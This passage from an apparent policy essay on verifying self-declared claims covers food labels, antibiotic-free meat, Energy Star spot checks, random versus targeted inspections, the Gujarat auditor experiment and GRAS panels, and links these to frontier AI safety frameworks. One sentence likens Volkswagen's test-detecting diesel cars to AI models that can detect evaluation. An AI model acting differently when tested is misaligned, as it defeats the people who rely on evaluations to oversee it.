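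Since 2016, Chile has gone further than a table of figures by requiring a black octagonal warning on the front of any packaged food that exceeds a set concentration of sugar, sodium, saturated fat or calories. *Single-Threshold Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2024) found that consumers' sugar intake fell by 9 percent and calorie intake by 6 percent. Part of the fall came from shoppers, who mostly switched to healthier products of the same type and responded more when they learned something new from the warning. The rest came from companies that changed their recipes.

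Many of the new recipes for Chilean breakfast cereals put sugar and calories just below the 2016 thresholds, according to a report on a study of the cereal market in the trade magazine Food Processing. The changes removed 17 calories and 1.3 grams of sugar per serving. The Global Food Research Program's *Nutrient warning labels yield healthier food supply for Chile* reports that, across the whole food supply, the share of products that would need a warning fell from 71 percent before the law to 53 percent in 2020, after its strictest phase began.

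Products bunch just below the limit because that is enough to avoid the octagon. Suppose the limit is 10 grams of sugar per 100 grams. A maker that cuts sugar from 11 grams to 9.9 loses the octagon. Another that cuts from 30 to 15 removes far more sugar but keeps the octagon. A third, at 5 grams, could add sugar almost up to the limit without getting one. For this kind of reason, the cereal researchers warned that bunching might work against the law's health purpose, as Ingredients Network's *Nutrition warning labels prompt reformulation* (2022) reported. The octagon also doesn't distinguish a food at 9.9 grams from one at 1 gram.

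Still, a warning that tells readers little may change behaviour substantially, and the early health results are encouraging. *Chile scores rare success in tackling the childhood obesity epidemic* (Bowthorpe, 2026) reports a *Lancet* study which found that Chilean children exposed to the law were less likely to be overweight than slightly older groups. The law also restricted advertising and the sale of unhealthy food in schools, so we can't attribute the improvement to the octagonal warnings alone.

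### Claims in words

The label "raised without antibiotics" covers an animal's entire life, and government inspectors see very little of that life. A laboratory can disprove the claim by finding a drug in the carcass, but finding none doesn't prove it, because an animal that received antibiotics as a calf may have no trace left at slaughter.

By 2022, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which approves "Raised Without Antibiotics" labels, had evidence that some of them were false. Researchers had tested certified cattle at one slaughterhouse over seven months for a study in *Science*. According to CIDRAP's *Testing finds antibiotics in 'Raised Without Antibiotics' cattle*, 42 percent of the feed yards had supplied at least one animal that tested positive. About 15 percent of the certified cattle came from lots with at least one positive animal, and in 5 percent of the lots every animal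 tested positive. One sick calf in the wrong pen could explain a single positive result, but not positive results across an entire lot.

USDA then ran a broader spot check. It tested liver and kidney samples from 196 cattle at 84 slaughterhouses in 34 states for more than 180 drugs, Food Safety Magazine reported. About 20 percent of the samples contained antibiotic residues. If the sample was random, chance alone could make that figure about six percentage points too high or too low. The true share of treated animals may be higher, since the test misses drugs that have left the body. A positive result does not show who was responsible, because the company that prints the label relies on the word of the feed yard, which relies on the word of the ranch.

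The consequences were mild. In August 2024 USDA published a new guideline urging companies to do more to verify their claims, and warned that it would act against false ones. DTN's *USDA Tests No-Antibiotics Meat Claims* (2024) reports that USDA also told the slaughterhouses about their positive results. But it did not publish their names or say what action it would take against them. Farm Forward (2025), a campaign group, obtained the names through a freedom of information request. The news site Sentient reported that they included the meat companies JBS, Cargill and Tyson. Until then, shoppers knew that about a fifth of the samples had failed but not which brands to avoid, so the finding damaged honest producers' labels as much as false ones.

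This claim was at least specific enough for a laboratory to contradict. USDA treats "climate-friendly" and "raised using regenerative agriculture practices" as the same sort of voluntary marketing claim, according to the PNW Ag Network. No test could show that beef is not climate-friendly unless the producer first defined the term, for instance by stating the greenhouse gas emissions per kilogram of beef. A producer can also make a true claim that is equally true of its competitors. For example, an American chicken company may advertise chicken without added hormones, although federal rules bar all producers from giving hormones to chickens.

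### Plans that companies write for themselves

Some risks vary so much between workplaces that a regulator cannot say in advance what each company should measure or do. One response is to make every company study its own risks and write its own plan. Coglianese and Nash (2006) call this a management-based strategy, because it acts on how a firm manages itself. Their example is Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own programme. Its members must assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan, train their employees and tell neighbours about the risks. The programme does not prescribe safety equipment or a level of performance.

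Food safety law uses plans of this kind, called hazard analysis and critical control points. The company lists what could go wrong at each stage of production and identifies the stages where control is essential. For each of these stages, it sets a limit, a way to monitor it and a response if the limit is missed. It then keeps records to show that it followed the plan. A company that cooks chicken, for example, might name Salmonella as the hazard and cooking as the critical control point, with a limit of 74 degrees Celsius at the centre of the meat. A worker measures the temperature of each batch, writes it down and returns any batch below 74 degrees to the oven.

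The easiest way for an inspector to test this plan is to check that the document exists and has all the required parts, but that mostly tests the company's paperwork. An inspector can also read the temperature log and probe a chicken to see whether the company follows its plan. A company can make that test easy to pass by writing that staff will cook the meat "thoroughly", or by setting a limit so low that every batch will meet it. A company might also follow a strict plan and still sell contaminated chicken because it overlooked a hazard, such as raw meat stored above cooked. Only a test of the finished chicken would reveal that. When USDA made these plans compulsory for meat and poultry in 1996, it also set limits for Salmonella and took its own samples.

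The best evidence on whether a duty to plan changes what companies do comes from state laws on toxic chemicals in the US. Fourteen states required factories to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing these chemicals, but let each factory choose the methods and the size of the reduction. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used the differences between states to compare factories that had to plan with factories that did not.

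The planning laws were associated with a drop of roughly 30 percent in toxic releases. Plants that had to plan were also more likely to change their processes to create less waste. Bennear could detect the effect for about six years after a state adopted its law, but not after that.

The fading has at least two plausible explanations. Plants may have used the first few reviews to find cheap reductions, such as fixing a leaking valve or dropping an unnecessary solvent, which plants in other states found later on their own. In that case the laws brought reductions forward by several years, which is a real gain even though the gap eventually closed. Alternatively, plants may have started copying their answers from the previous year's review. A regulator who believes this explanation would want to vary the questions or send someone new to ask them.

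The 30 percent figure also deserves some caution because it comes from the plants' own reports to the Toxics Release Inventory, and a plant that reviews its processes may also revise its estimates. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a separate study of pollution prevention programmes, found strong evidence that they can affect toxic releases, but warned that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them. States that pass planning laws may also discourage pollution in other ways, and a comparison between states can't always separate the effects of those measures from the effect of the plans.

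A frontier AI safety framework is more like these plans than a nutrition label, because the developer decides which dangers to assess, where to set the limits and what to do when they are reached. Bennear's result suggests that requiring a company to write such a document can change its conduct for some years, but it is not evidence that the plans were truthful or that an outsider could have learned much from them. The factories also had advantages that an AI developer may lack. They already had to publish figures for the chemicals they released, so someone could look for an effect. They could also save money by wasting less solvent, whereas a developer usually loses money if it delays a model because of its own framework.

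Whichever kind of content a regulator chooses, a few features make it easier to test:

- The declaration contains a quantity or an event that someone else can observe, such as the grams of fat in a dressing or a drug in a kidney.
- The rule fixes the units, the checking method and the permitted error before anyone declares.
- The declarer gives the figures behind any score or pass mark, so that readers can tell a product just inside the limit from one far inside it.
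- A plan states its limits in terms that the company could be seen to miss, with a named response, a deadline and dated records.
- Someone measures a result that the plan is supposed to improve, such as the share of chickens with Salmonella, without relying on the company's account.

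## Spot checks: how often, how random and how predictable

For many years Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, relied on manufacturers' declarations, which laboratories could easily have tested but seldom did. A refrigerator maker, for example, stated the product's energy use on a form and certified that it met the standard. By 2009 the label covered more than 40,000 models. Federal agencies generally had to buy labelled products, and buyers of some labelled products could claim tax credits or rebates, so a manufacturer could gain a lot from a false declaration.

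In 2009 GAO investigators invented four manufacturing companies, gave each a website and a rented mailbox, and applied for the Energy Star label for 20 products that did not exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that 15 of them received it. Officials rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended. One of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock. An automated system flagged only unusual energy figures for review, and the clock's figures were plausible, so probably nobody read the description. Officials did query a dehumidifier supposedly 20 percent more efficient than any other on their list, but they granted the label after the fake company confirmed the figure by email.

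Only four of the 20 products needed verification by an outside body. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after contacting the named testing institute and learning that it had not tested the fan. They also rejected a light bulb that had no results from an accredited laboratory. The third, an air cleaner, had to meet a safety laboratory's standard. The company's website pictured it as a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it, and the application left the laboratory's file number blank, but officials accepted an emailed assurance. The fourth, a string of lights, was among the products that got no answer. Outside verification stopped a fake only when officials insisted on evidence from the outside body.

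According to the ENERGY STAR website, an outside certification body must now certify a product's test data before the maker can use the label. These bodies also take products off the shelf and have them tested. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* reports that in 2023 laboratories tested 1,218 models, 94 percent complied, and EPA disqualified 74.

The sting and the 2023 tests measured different things, so they are not a before-and-after comparison. The sting tested whether a dishonest applicant could get the label. It included no genuine goods, so it can't be used to estimate how many labelled refrigerators were inefficient. The nearest earlier figure for genuine goods is EPA's statement that 98 percent of the products tested in a 2009 review met the requirements, reported in Builder's *Government Fortifies Energy Star Product Testing*. On these figures, compliance fell from 98 to 94 percent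 after the government tightened the rules.

The fall may be real, but a change in which products the laboratories tested is at least as likely an explanation. Around the time of the sting, EPA tested only high-volume products. Now EPA nominates up to half of the tested models and the rest are random, according to ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing Roles and Responsibilities*. If EPA nominates models it has doubts about, the tests will find more failures than a purely random sample would. For instance, failure rates of 10 percent in the nominated half and 2 percent in the random half would produce the overall 6 percent.

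Failure rates also differ widely between products. Lighting accounted for 132 of the models tested in 2023 and 45 of the 74 disqualified. Some of those 45 had failed tests in an earlier year, so the exact failure rate is unclear, but the figures suggest that about a third of the tested lights failed, compared with less than 3 percent of all other products. EPA now more closely supervises light bulb makers with high failure rates.

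### What a check changes

Inspectors usually visit the firms they suspect, so inspected firms may have worse records than others even when inspections work. To measure the effect of inspections, researchers need an agency that chooses firms at random, or a case in which the timing of inspections had little to do with suspicion.

The Norwegian environmental agency used a random draw to decide which of two kinds of audit a firm got. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) studied a population of about 2,000 firms that imported goods such as toys, electronics and construction products from Asia, many of which were likely to contain hazardous substances. The agency carried out 534 audits up to 2010. In 114 of them, an official visited the firm and filled in a form. In the other 420, the firm filled in the form itself and posted it back.

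The agency found at least one violation at 54 percent of the firms that officials visited, but at only 30 percent of those that audited themselves. Because the draw made the two groups alike, the gap means self-audits missed about 44 percent of the offending firms that a visit would have caught. Some importers may have failed to report violations because they did not know the rules, but Telle could not separate ignorance from evasion. The agency also did not record how serious each violation was.

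Audits also affected what firms did later. Among firms that had not been audited the year before, 41 percent had a violation, compared with 26 percent of those that had. The violation rate fell by 28 percentage points after a visit and by 12 after a self-audit. However, most audits in the study were self-audits, so part of the improvement may come from firms learning which answers to give.

The threat of an audit had no measurable effect. Before the programme began, the agency wrote to randomly chosen importers that it would audit more firms. It later found violations at 41 percent of the firms that got the letter and 33 percent of those that did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Telle attributes this to the agency's practice of normally starting with a warning and penalising only firms that fail to respond. A firm that expects a second chance loses little by waiting for an inspection.

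Danish taxpayers did respond to letters, though not by much. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. A year later it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. According to Telle, the letters stated a 50 or 100 percent chance of an audit, far more specific than the Norwegian agency's promise. Both the letters and the earlier audits had significant effects on self-reported income, but Telle puts the effect of an earlier audit at only about 1 percent of income.

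Whether a third party also reported the income to the authority mattered more than audits did. When one did, evasion was close to zero, and neither audits nor letters changed what people declared. Evasion was substantial when the taxpayer was the only source. For example, if an employer reports a salary of 300,000 kroner, the employee gains nothing by declaring 250,000, because the authority can see the mismatch without an audit. If a plumber is paid in cash, the authority has no second report to compare with the plumber's declaration.

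For a regulator with few inspectors, a second report from someone with no reason to lie may therefore be more useful than extra audits. Telle suggests that environmental agencies could collect comparable information from other firms in the supply chain. This depends on the two parties having different interests, so a customer who got a discount for paying a plumber in cash would be a poor source.

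Regulators can also inspect the auditors. Until 2002, American audit firms reviewed one another's work, normally at most once every three years. After Enron's collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audits and its quality controls. Unlike the back-checks of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, these inspections do not usually repeat the auditor's work from scratch. The Board began with limited inspections of the four largest firms in 2003, moved to full inspections in 2004, and first inspected the small firms at different times over the following three years.

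*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) used this staggered start to test whether inspections made company accounts more believable. If investors trust a company's reported profits, its share price should move further when those profits differ from analysts' forecasts. The study compared 4,289 companies that had US auditors with 579 US-listed foreign companies whose auditors the Board did not yet inspect. In the first group, an earnings surprise of 1 percent moved a company's share price by 3.7 percent before the inspections and by about 4.4 percent afterwards, an increase of nearly a fifth.

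Among clients of small auditors, the reaction rose to about 4.7 percent. This comparison is cleaner in one respect, because it compares American companies whose auditors had already been inspected with others whose auditors had yet to be inspected. But it uses only 1,338 annual observations, and the result was not statistically significant when the analysis allowed for fixed differences between companies.

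The Board does not reveal which audits it inspected, so investors were reacting more strongly to accounts even though no inspector had looked at most of them. Spot checks should have this effect, because the possibility of inspection, and the changes an auditor makes after one, also improve the rest of the auditor's work. Still, the study measures what investors believed, and they could have been wrong. The new regime also brought heavier penalties and new auditing standards, and Gipper and colleagues cannot separate their effects from those of the inspections.

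### How long a false declaration can last

The Norwegian and Danish results do not tell a regulator how often to check. A simple calculation helps with that. If a declarer faces the same chance q of a check each year, independently of earlier years, the chance of escaping for n years is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If the chance of a spot check is 10 percent each year, someone who keeps making false declarations avoids being checked for five years with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Doubling the yearly chance to 20 percent cuts this to 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

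| Yearly chance of a check | Escapes for 5 years | Escapes for 10 years | Average wait for the first check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 90 percent | 82 percent | 50 years |
| 5 percent | 77 percent | 60 percent | 20 years |
| 10 percent | 59 percent | 35 percent | 10 years |
| 20 percent | 33 percent | 11 percent | 5 years |
| 50 percent | 3 percent | 0.1 percent | 2 years |

The Norwegian agency made about 38 visits a year among some 2,000 importers, so the average chance of a visit was roughly 2 percent a year, higher for riskier firms and lower for others. A typical importer who understood these numbers could reasonably have expected, even after reading the agency's letter, to see no inspector for decades.

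The last column matters for penalties. At a 10 percent rate, a persistent liar collects the gains from ten years of false declarations on average before the first check. If the penalty takes back only the latest year's gain, the liar keeps the gains from the other nine years.

All these figures assume that a check always finds the falsehood. If it finds only 80 percent of falsehoods, the chance of going undetected for five years at a 10 percent rate rises from 59 to 66 percent. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that each new check is just as likely to find a falsehood that earlier checks missed. A firm that hides a violation in one self-audit will probably hide it in the next. A refinery whose formula leaves out leaks will pass every review that checks only its arithmetic. In such cases an occasional check of a different kind, such as measuring the air at the refinery's fence, is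 more useful than frequent repeats of the same one.

A regulator may also want to know how common false declarations are overall. The precision of that estimate depends mainly on how many declarations the regulator checks, and hardly at all on how many are filed. If 10 percent of declarations are false, a random sample of 100 will usually give an estimate between 4 and 16 percent, and a sample of 1,000 between 8 and 12 percent, whether there are 50,000 declarations or 5 million. If a single company files hundreds of declarations and a tenth of them are false, 22 random checks have a 90 percent chance of catching at least one. A small regulator can therefore learn a lot about a large regime, even when it checks too rarely to worry any individual declarer.

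### Checks that declarers can see coming

The calculation also assumes that nobody knows when a check is due. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule announced in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data and found that the air was significantly worse on the other five days. Polluters appear to have cut emissions briefly on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and the city risked breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts.

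According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the gaps were largest in parts of California, Montana, southern Texas and the Midwest, and were closely associated with mining and wood product manufacturing. A correlation across counties cannot show which plants were responsible. But it is hard to think of an innocent reason for air to improve every sixth day, because neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle.

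Checking one day in six is a high rate, about 60 days a year, and a polluter who could not predict those days would almost certainly be checked within a month. But if the calendar is published, the polluter can avoid all 60. Regulators could instead draw the days by lot and keep each one secret until that morning. They would get the same number of readings, and polluters could not tell in advance which days were unchecked. This would be some extra trouble for staff, who could no longer plan their visits around a fixed schedule.

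Random dates do not help if the people being judged control the instrument. Local governments run many American air monitors and face consequences if the readings are too high. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors stopped working on days when the local government itself had forecast bad air. At one monitor in Jersey City, the sampling rate was 33 percent lower on days with a pollution alert. A regulator who averages the available readings will then underestimate pollution, even if every reading is accurate. Regulators can count the gaps and investigate those that coincide with forecasts of bad air. They can also replace each missing reading with a deliberately high value, so that a local government is worse off shutting down a monitor than reporting an honest measurement.

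Some declarers can recognise a test whatever day it takes place. Volkswagen's American diesel cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the official laboratory test, but EPA announced in 2015 that they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount on the road. GAO's Energy Star report noted that *Consumer Reports* and Department of Energy officials had found that makers of household appliances may use computer controls to influence the results of energy tests. The same problem arises with AI models that can detect when they are being evaluated.

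A surprise visit with the usual test would not have caught the diesel cars, because they responded to the test itself. A regulator needs measurements from ordinary use, such as emissions on a public road or the electricity a refrigerator draws in someone's kitchen. These measurements are noisier, since drivers and kitchens differ, so the regulator has to allow a larger margin of error. They are still useful for comparison with laboratory results, because traffic and hills cannot explain why a car emits 40 times its laboratory figure on the road.

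A random draw can still create periods when a firm knows it won't be checked, if the rules exempt anyone checked recently. According to ENERGY STAR, if the draw picks a model that laboratories tested the year before, the certification body chooses a different one. This avoids paying twice to test the same design and does little harm if the design stays the same. But a maker who switched to a cheaper compressor after passing would know that the model wouldn't be tested for another year. The exemption would be a greater mistake for conduct that a firm can change overnight, such as waste disposal, where a firm that passed last month should still face some chance of a visit this month.

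### Targeting, and why some checks should stay random

Purely random checks fall mostly on honest declarers. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 firms and can check 100 a year. In a high-risk group of 100 firms, 40 percent of declarations are false, compared with 5 percent among the other 900. That makes 40 false declarations in the first group and 45 in the second. A random sample of 100 firms would find about 8 or 9 of these 85, while checking the whole high-risk group would find 40.

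Targeting has this advantage only when the regulator can tell which firms are risky. Past results are often a good guide, as with the light bulb makers in Energy Star. Tips are another guide. Competitors test one another's appliances, and complaints from LG's competitors led to an agreement between the government and LG on how to test some of the company's refrigerators. But tips depend on what outsiders can see. Before 2007, the Norwegian agency considered auditing importers only when somebody tipped it off, and judging by its later results, it was missing a great many violations.

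Targeting also helps when the worst cases need a deeper check than a regulator could afford to give everyone. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2017) argues that random tax audits work well for simple evasion, such as undeclared self-employment income, but poorly for evasion by the very rich. A random sample contains too few very rich people, and their evasion may pass through banks and lawyers in ways that an ordinary audit would not uncover. To find it, a tax authority has to select rich taxpayers deliberately and spend much more time on each.

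If all the checks go to high-risk firms, however, the other 900 soon notice that they are never checked. The 45 firms among them that make false declarations are then safe from checks, and others may follow. If the share of false declarations in that group rose from 5 to 10 percent, there would be 45 more, exceeding the 40 that the targeted checks found. Firms can also learn what puts them in the high-risk group and moderate their false claims to stay out of it. Energy Star's automated screen looked for unusual energy figures, so an invented product with ordinary figures passed without question.

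The regulator's knowledge also goes out of date. An inspector who visits only suspected firms will keep finding violations there and may take this as proof that the suspicion was right, but won't learn about new problems elsewhere. Regulators need random checks of supposedly safe firms to find out whether those firms are still safe.

A regulator that combines targeted and random checks can still find most of the false declarations it would find by targeting alone. If it makes 70 checks in the high-risk group and 30 at random among the other firms, it finds about 30 false declarations a year, compared with 40 if it makes all 100 checks in the high-risk group. Every firm then faces some chance of a check. Thirty checks a year are too few to measure a 5 percent rate of false declarations among low-risk firms well, but results over several years would show whether the rate was rising. Low-risk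 firms have only about a 3 percent chance of being checked each year, so the random checks will deter them only if the penalty is heavy.

The Norwegian agency combined random selection and targeting in another way. It grouped importers by type, size and potential harm, then selected firms at random within each group, drawing more heavily from some groups to reach the potentially more harmful firms. Because selection within each group was random, no importer could predict a visit, and Telle could measure the effects of the audits.

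Any mixture makes the raw results misleading unless the regulator adjusts for it. In the example with 70 and 30 checks, about 30 percent of the checks find a false declaration, although only 8.5 percent of all declarations are false. To get the true figure, the regulator weights each group's failure rate by its share of the firms. Here, 10 percent of the firms have a failure rate of 40 percent and 90 percent have a rate of 5 percent, which gives 8.5 percent overall. An outsider can do the same calculation only if the regulator publishes the results for each group separately and states how it chose the firms.

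## Who should choose and pay the checker

A regulator that cannot afford many random checks often requires declarers to hire outside auditors. The declarer then pays for people who know how to test a declaration, but the auditors have a reason to please the declarer, who can hire someone else next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how much this conflict distorted pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, and tested a remedy in a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator.

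### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

Auditors depended on plants for their income, despite rules that seemed strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But a firm that had to leave one plant after three years needed another to hire it, and a reputation for leniency made that more likely.

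Many auditors apparently charged too little to have taken all the measurements. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travel and sampling alone cost about 26,000 rupees, or roughly $520 at the time. Plants under the ordinary system reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for the whole audit, and auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement, so its staff reviewed them mostly as a formality.

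### The experiment

The study covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to file these audits, most of them textile factories. A random draw put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of an audit and leave a small profit.
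- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, which means they returned unannounced and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

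To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary. If an auditor reported 140 units, the back-check found 200 and the standard deviation was 120, the score would be −0.5. A single low score is weak evidence of misreporting, because the median back-check took place ten days after the audit and pollution changes from day to day. But over many readings, chance differences should largely cancel out, so an auditor whose average stays well below zero is probably understating pollution on purpose.

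A small number of spot checks is also more effective when used to check auditors. If each plant has an independent 20 percent chance of a back-check, any one plant will probably avoid it, but an auditor who files false reports on ten plants has only an 11 percent chance of avoiding back-checks at all ten.

### What the back-checks found

Late in the second year, the researchers had the engineering colleges back-check a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not know their readings could be checked. The back-checks found 56 percent of readings within the legal limit, while the auditors had reported about 85 percent. Duflo and colleagues conclude that 29 percent of the readings were false reports of compliance. The sample over-represented plants whose auditors also worked under the new rules, so the figure may not hold for every auditor in the state.

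The auditors' figures for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, look invented. The limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and 73 percent of the reported readings were between 75 and 100 percent of it. Only 19 percent of the back-checks fell in that range, and 59 percent were over the limit. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

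Under the new rules, the gap between reported and actual compliance shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some false reporting continued. For particulates, 39 percent of reported readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of back-check readings.

Plants were assigned to the new rules at random, but audit firms volunteered to work under them, so the results might have arisen because honest firms volunteered and dishonest ones stayed away. However, some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the two sets of rules and found that readings at plants under the new rules were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. Because the same firms reported differently when the terms of their work changed, a regulator who responds to false audits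 only by demanding better-qualified auditors may achieve little.

### Which part did the work

The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got all four. With only 473 plants, testing each change separately would have given results too imprecise to be useful.

The parts also seem to depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money and invent the readings as before. If plants still choose their auditors, back-checks have to deter auditors who can win business by being lenient. Random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of sampling.

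The accuracy bonuses were the only part of the new rules that started at a different time, so their effect can be partly separated from the rest. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, while reports under the old rules stayed roughly flat. This is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison, since something else may have changed that season. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules where they had recently been back-checked, which suggests that the risk of a back-check improves accuracy by itself.

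### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues had pollution measured at all the plants they could reach. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the comparison group, and almost all of the improvement was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the highest readings are capped. The researchers give reasons to believe those readings were genuine.

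With more honest audits, the share of plants obeying the law rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The increase was small because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst ones, which could improve a lot and still break the law. For one common measure of organic pollution in water, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre and the standard deviation was about 200, so a plant that cut its reading from 400 to 350 would still have been far over the limit.

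The dirtiest plants reacted because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was less than 50 percent over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits would probably have reduced pollution less under a regulator that seldom punished plants.

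Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but the benefit figure rests on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters only on the day of the visit. Each year, about 30 percent of the plants under the new rules filed no audit, much as before. The experiment lasted two years, which may be too short for auditors and back-checkers to begin colluding.

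Gujarat's regulator adopted part of the package on 23 January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the study. The new guidelines provided for assigning auditors at random and checking the accuracy of their work.

### Auditors in supply chains

The Gujarat evidence covers one state and one kind of audit, but a similar pattern appears in a very different industry. Many clothing and electronics brands have auditors check their suppliers' factories for unsafe or illegal working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit or when an individual auditor had been to the factory before. They also reported fewer when the audit team was less experienced, less trained or all male.

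These auditors were not randomly assigned, so the differences could partly reflect the factories. A factory that pays for its own audit may be better run than one whose customer insists on paying. But the result on payment agrees with the experiment. The result on returning auditors concerns individuals, so a regulator that wants rotation should change the people as well as the firm. The results on experience and training suggest that independence alone is not enough when choosing auditors, since an inexperienced auditor may miss problems that an experienced one would find.

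### When the maker picks the judges

American food law lets companies choose who judges the safety of an ingredient, which is much harder to recheck than the quantities auditors in Gujarat had to report. A 1958 law requires FDA to approve food additives before sale, but exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). The exemption was meant for common ingredients such as vinegar and flour, according to *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023). FDA has interpreted the law as letting a manufacturer decide for itself that a substance qualifies, even a new one, without telling the agency.

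Makers can notify FDA voluntarily. Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, examined all 451 notices that makers submitted between 1997 and 2012 to see who had judged the substance safe. An employee of the maker did so in 22 percent of cases, an employee of a consulting firm selected by the maker in 13 percent, and an expert panel picked by the maker or its consultant in 64 percent. No notice relied on a standing panel chosen by a third party.

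The same experts served repeatedly. The 290 panels had 1,004 seats, filled by 216 people who averaged fewer than five seats each. One person sat on 128 panels. Ten people sat on at least 27 each, and 78 percent of the panels included at least one of those ten.

This establishes a conflict of interest, but does not show that any decision was wrong. Neltner and colleagues acknowledge this and add that experienced panelists may know the safety criteria better than newcomers. A critic quoted in NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* argued that Neltner's team should be pleased to see such a distinguished toxicologist on so many panels.

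The notices cannot settle the dispute, because a maker has no reason to send FDA a notice after its own panel has called a substance unsafe. An expert who rejected half the substances he reviewed would look the same in these records as one who approved them all, though makers would probably hire the second more often. The study also could not cover substances that makers never reported. Neltner and colleagues cite an estimate that there are about 1,000 of these.

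FDA's 2017 draft guidance on convening panels advised makers to form a new panel for each substance and to keep organisers from sitting on their own panels. Matouskova and colleagues reviewed 403 notices from 2015 to 2020 and found that none of the panels convened in the three years after the draft had followed it. Seven people held 46 percent of the seats. A managing partner at one consulting firm often sat on panels the firm had convened. Two of the three reviewers had also worked on the 2013 study, so the finding that no panel followed the draft is a judgement by established critics of the system, but the count of seats does not depend on their opinion. The guidance was not binding, and makers had little to gain from following it.

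Sometimes a maker skips the safety judgement altogether. In 2010, after reports of deaths and serious injuries among young drinkers, FDA asked four companies whether they had concluded that caffeine was safe in alcoholic drinks, and none had. Neltner and colleagues found no other case in those fifteen years in which FDA asked for a safety judgement it had not received.

### The 2026 proposal

In August 2026, FDA proposed to make the notices mandatory. Companies could still sell a substance before and during FDA's review, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026). The agency acknowledges that it has no authority to require approval, and it does not assert that failing to notify would make a food illegal. It would only consider the failure when deciding which substances to review first. FDA officials repeated in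 October that the exemption from approval would stay (Sherman, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*, 2026).

For a substance already on sale, the maker could file a short form giving its name, its use and evidence that it was on the market. The form would not have to give the basis for calling the substance safe. FDA would list these forms publicly without reviewing them, and shoppers might mistake the list for an endorsement. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, called the proposal an important step but complained that it lacked clear enforcement and left a major gap for chemicals already in food (CSPI 2026).

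HHS is taking comments until 9 December 2026, and nothing changes unless FDA issues a final rule. Makers would then have to notify FDA of new substances starting about 20 months after the rule is published. The proposal would give FDA a much better record of what is in food and a chance to question weak safety cases it would otherwise never see. But makers would still choose the people who make the initial safety judgement.

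### The case for auditors whom the company pays

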